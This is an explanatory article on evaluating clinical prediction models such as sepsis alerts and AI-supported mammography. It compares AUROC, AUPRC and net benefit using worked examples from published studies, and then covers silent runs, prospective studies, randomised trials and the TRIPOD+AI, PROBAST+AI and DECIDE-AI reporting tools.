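| Places of the two patients with the outcome | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Second and sixth | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| First and sixth | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Second and fifth | 0.75 | 0.45 |

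Which improvement matters more depends on what staff do with the ranking. If a hospital has one free intensive care bed, the improvement at the top matters more. If a screening programme wants to miss as few cancers as possible, it will use a low threshold, so the improvement lower down matters more. The rarity of the outcome doesn't determine which metric to use. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing methods with no particular use in mind and for cases where missing a patient is the worst error. They recommend AUPRC where false alarms are the worst error and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when choosing which molecules to test in a laboratory.

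They also argue that AUPRC can favour groups in which the outcome is more common, because those groups supply most of the high scores. In a simulation, 5 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another had the outcome. A procedure repeatedly tried small random changes to the ranking and kept the best one. Choosing changes by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, but choosing them by AUPRC made it worse in the low-risk group. On four real datasets, including MIMIC, the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of the outcome. These findings are more a reason to check each group separately than to expect harm every time.

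The Mass General Brigham data show how AUPRC can confuse a comparison. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model against three official definitions of sepsis:

| Definition of sepsis | Share of encounters | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 (used for US hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 (used to train the model) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (used for public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

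The model separated patients with and without sepsis best under SEP-1. The paper's summary says performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of AUPRC. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.029 for Sepsis-3 and 0.012 for SEP-1, so part of the reason for Sepsis-3's higher AUPRC is that it is more than twice as common.

McDermott and colleagues advise on which measure to use when choosing between models, and they do not object to reporting both. A hospital that worries about false alarms can count them at the threshold it plans to use, which is more informative than an average over thresholds it would never choose.

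### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the two kinds of error on one scale. For $N$ patients, with $TP$ true alerts, $FP$ false alerts and a risk $p$ at which staff would act, it is:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p$ = 10 per cent, the weight $p/(1-p)$ is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel the benefit of one true alert. A system that never raises an alert has a net benefit of zero, so a model is worth using only if its net benefit is positive.

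The figures that Kamran and colleagues published for Epic's original sepsis model are enough for a worked example. There were 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Counting scores until discharge, sensitivity was 79 per cent and positive predictive value 16 per cent. The steps are:

1. True alerts are 79 per cent of 3,766, or about 2,975.
2. These are 16 per cent of all flagged patients, so the model flagged 2,975 / 0.16, or about 18,595.
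3. The other 15,620 alerts were false.
4. Net benefit is 2,975/77,582 − (15,620/77,582)/9, which is 0.0383 − 0.0224, or about +0.016.

The same steps for all three of the study's cut-offs give:

| Scores counted | True alerts | False alerts | True alerts per stay | False alerts per stay, divided by 9 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 2,975 | 15,620 | 0.0383 | 0.0224 | +0.016 |
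| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 1,431 | 16,457 | 0.0184 | 0.0236 | −0.005 |
| Before clinicians ordered tests or treatment | 753 | 14,307 | 0.0097 | 0.0205 | −0.011 |

A net benefit of +0.016 is equivalent to 16 true alerts per 1,000 stays with no false ones. But this figure includes credit for alerts about patients who already had sepsis. Without those alerts, the net benefit is negative, so at this exchange rate the hospital would do better with no alerts.

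The results are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. A positive predictive value reported as 8 per cent could be anything from 7.5 to 8.5 per cent, so the second result could be between about −0.007 and −0.004. Rounding can't make it positive, because an alert has a positive net benefit only if its positive predictive value is higher than $p$.

The choice of 10 per cent matters more than the rounding. If an alert only requires a nurse to check a pulse and a temperature, a hospital might accept 19 false alarms per true one, which puts $p$ at 5 per cent. The net benefit before the sepsis criteria is then about +0.007. At still lower values of $p$, the model must also be compared with checking everybody. About 3.9 per cent of the patients it did not flag in that row had sepsis, so a hospital willing to act at a risk of 3 per cent should check them too. The alert is therefore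 worth having only if $p$ lies between about 4 and 8 per cent. In the bottom row, the range is 4.8 to 5 per cent, so hardly any hospital would want the alert.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a decision curve, which plots a model's net benefit over the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. Even a good model may do little better than treating everyone. At a threshold of 10 per cent, ADNEX, which had an AUROC of 0.91, flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. ADNEX spared 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery but missed 20 cancers, and the gain is small because a 10 per cent threshold counts one missed cancer as heavily as nine unnecessary operations.

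Net benefit and AUROC can also order hospitals differently. These are approximate net benefits at $p$ = 10 per cent for Epic's newer model, worked out from Wong and colleagues' results with the threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | Positive predictive value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | +0.006 |
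| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | +0.026 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | +0.014 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | +0.006 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but tied with Michigan for the lowest net benefit, mainly because few of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis. Net benefit can't exceed the share of patients who have the outcome. It measures a model's value to one hospital, so it's a poor way to compare how well models perform at different hospitals.

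Net benefit has no meaning for many ad hoc tasks. For example, nobody bases a decision on the risk that a patient will have another chloride test, so there is no threshold $p$ to put into the formula, and AUROC is the sensible measure for such a task. If a researcher can't name a plausible $p$, the task can be used to rank methods but not to support a claim about care.

### Which measures to report

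In guidance published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025, Van Calster and colleagues review 32 measures. They recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. Sensitivity and positive predictive value may accompany these but should not replace them.

In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues agree about calibration and net benefit but want more attention to the relevant range of thresholds. They would check calibration near the threshold, and select models by their average net benefit over that range or by an AUROC restricted to it. Van Calster and colleagues reject the restricted AUROC because a minimum acceptable sensitivity does not correspond to any fixed trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Their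 objection seems right, and average net benefit avoids this problem while still focusing on the relevant thresholds.

Even a perfect decision curve counts every true alert as a benefit, which assumes that a clinician reads the alert, believes it and does something that works. Stored records can't test that assumption.

### Running the model silently

The next stage is the silent run that Patel and colleagues recommend, in which staff do not see the predictions. It tests the real data feed, including late laboratory results and missing entries.

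Dutta and colleagues did this for 198,494 encounters in 2024, after training the model on their own hospitals' records. At the threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity, it flagged 21 per cent of encounters and caught 82 per cent of the sepsis cases, a median of 3.4 hours before onset. About one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. The model had a net benefit only at low thresholds, which are appropriate when false alarms do little harm. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50 per cent.

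A silent run also lets a hospital compare ways of delivering alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the same model silently in three hospitals around Boston, using the version that Epic supplies without local training. Judged by each patient's highest score, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts per true one. They then checked, for every hour of every stay, whether a high score in the past two hours was followed by sepsis within the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts per true one. A hospital that accepts nine false alerts per true one would therefore want the model if staff respond once per patient, but not if they respond to every alert.

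Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over eight hours and reported an AUROC of 0.84. Local training may explain some of the difference, but the way the AUROC was calculated probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so the model could not raise its score by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

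When Tuttle and colleagues silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because many patients who developed sepsis had triggered an early alert that suppressed the one closer to onset. This figure may understate how useful the alerts are, since a nurse who received the early alert might still have been watching the patient. Finding out whether that happens would require testing the alerts in live use.

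### Prospective studies with live alerts

In a prospective study, researchers follow patients forward while the model is in use. Wong and colleagues ran one at all four health systems, where staff received alerts from the newer model. The model warned a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or antibiotic, which leaves time to act. Staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

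An Epic spokesperson told Anuja Vaidya of TechTarget that this study independently validated the model. The study did validate the predictions, but Wong and colleagues did not design it to measure deaths or other outcomes, and it had no comparison group of patients whose doctors worked without alerts.

Using patients from before an alert went live as the comparison group is easy but risky. Epic's claim that its original model cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44 per cent matches the result of a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes and that an alert may make staff notice milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients a year and 20 of them die. If an alert leads staff to record 40 more patients with mild sepsis who would have recovered anyway, the death rate falls from 20 to about 14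 per cent, although the same 20 people die.

The largest prospective study of a sepsis alert evaluated the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). According to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022), Roy Adams of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the rate of death in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

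This is better evidence than an AUROC because it connects the use of the alert to what happened to patients. But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm. They may have been slower to respond to patients with unusual symptoms, or on nights when the ward was short of staff, and either could raise the risk of death on its own. Adjustment removes only the differences that the records capture. The study shows that a prompt response is associated with better survival, but every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it doesn't show how they would have fared in a hospital without TREWS.

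### Randomised trials

Randomisation solves both problems by letting chance decide whose care includes the model. *Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence* (MASAI), a Swedish trial, is a clear example in imaging. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, software highlighted suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk so that most needed only one reader.

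The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that, in early results, the software reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent and screening found 29 per cent more cancers without more false positives. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) describes a non-inferiority design, which tests whether the new approach is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance.

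In a trial of 105,934 women, the rate of interval cancers was lower with the software, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and says that the software reduced the rate by 12 per cent. But the rates correspond to about 82 cancers with the software and 93 without it, and chance alone would typically change that difference by about 13. The data are compatible with anything from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial therefore strongly supports the claim that one radiologist with the software can replace two for most women, but only weakly supports the claim that the software prevents interval cancers. It also used interval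 cancers as a proxy for deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years to count.

Trials of sepsis alerts are rarer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies from emergency care and found only three that measured real clinical results. One was a single-centre trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients. With the alert, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent under usual care. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but faster treatment alone does not show that fewer patients died.

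However, *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a broader review for AHRQ, the US agency responsible for research on health-care quality, found that sepsis prediction tools for adults had shown no effect on care processes, length of stay or deaths. It rated the evidence as low or insufficient, so the tools may still help. But the lack of a clear effect after years of high AUROCs is a good reason not to infer benefit from accurate predictions alone.

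A trial's result is also narrow. MASAI tested one product in one country's screening programme, and the Thai trial tested one alert in one hospital. A hospital with different staffing might not get the same result.

### How far each claim has to go

Few groups that develop methods can run a trial, and it would be unreasonable to ask them to. A trial needs about 9,400 patients with sepsis to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 15 to 13 per cent. The Michigan hospital that Kamran and colleagues studied had 3,766 in 27 months, so a trial there would last more than five years, by which time the developers would have replaced the model. Cabitza and colleagues complain that researchers have prospectively validated very few of the thousands of published medical models, but most of those models were not worth the expense.

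The sensible response is to match the cost to the claim:

| Claim | Cheapest adequate evidence |
|---|---|
| This method builds better predictors than that one | Stored records from more than one hospital, several tasks, paired comparisons |
| This model's risks are accurate enough to act on here | Stored local records, then a silent run, with calibration and net benefit |
| Staff respond to the alert and treat patients sooner | Live use with a comparison group at the same time, preferably randomised |
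| Patients do better | A randomised trial that counts deaths, complications or another outcome patients care about |

Some of these steps take less work than they appear to. Calculating net benefit requires only the stored predictions and a conversation with clinicians about $p$. A silent run uses a data connection that the hospital must build anyway. A hospital that has already decided to switch on an alert can do so ward by ward in random order, using the wards still waiting as the comparison group.

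An observational study is sometimes enough to reject a model. If a silent run shows that a model flags almost nobody before treatment has started, no trial is needed to rule it out as an early warning. The cheaper stages of evaluation are most useful for ruling models out, so it makes sense to run them first.

### Reporting guidelines and what they ask about the task

Three tools can help check such studies. Two are guidelines for authors, and the third, PROBAST+AI, is for people judging a finished study.

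| Tool | What it covers | What it asks about the task |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reports of studies that develop or test a prediction model | The model's purpose in the care pathway and its intended users; the outcome, its time horizon and the reason for choosing it |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Reviewers' judgements of a model's quality, risk of bias and relevance | Whether the inputs would be available when the model is used; whether the outcome and the interval before it are appropriate; whether the patients match those the reviewer cares about |
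| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reports of small, early studies of AI decision support in live use | Current practice, the intended users, how the system fits into their work and what effect on patients it should have |

Applying these questions to the 48-hour mortality task shows which rows of the earlier specification are blank. TRIPOD+AI would require authors to say who uses the prediction and why death before discharge is the right outcome. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI would mark down a model that predicts death from discharge codes, because nobody has those codes during the stay. DECIDE-AI also requires authors to report how often staff followed or overruled the system and what went wrong when they used it, and no benchmark dataset contains that information.

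Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both followed TRIPOD+AI, which makes their papers easier to check because readers can see which patients they excluded and the exact starting point for each prediction. But a reporting guideline can only make authors disclose a choice. Authors could satisfy the item on intended use by writing that the model will "support timely intervention", without naming anyone who would intervene.

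These tools are also designed for models that someone might use on patients. A paper that compares encoders on public tasks without proposing such a model can reasonably say that most of the questions do not apply. It could still answer two of them with little extra work, by stating for each task who would use the prediction and at what predicted risk they would act. If nobody would use the prediction, the paper should say so and claim only to compare methods.
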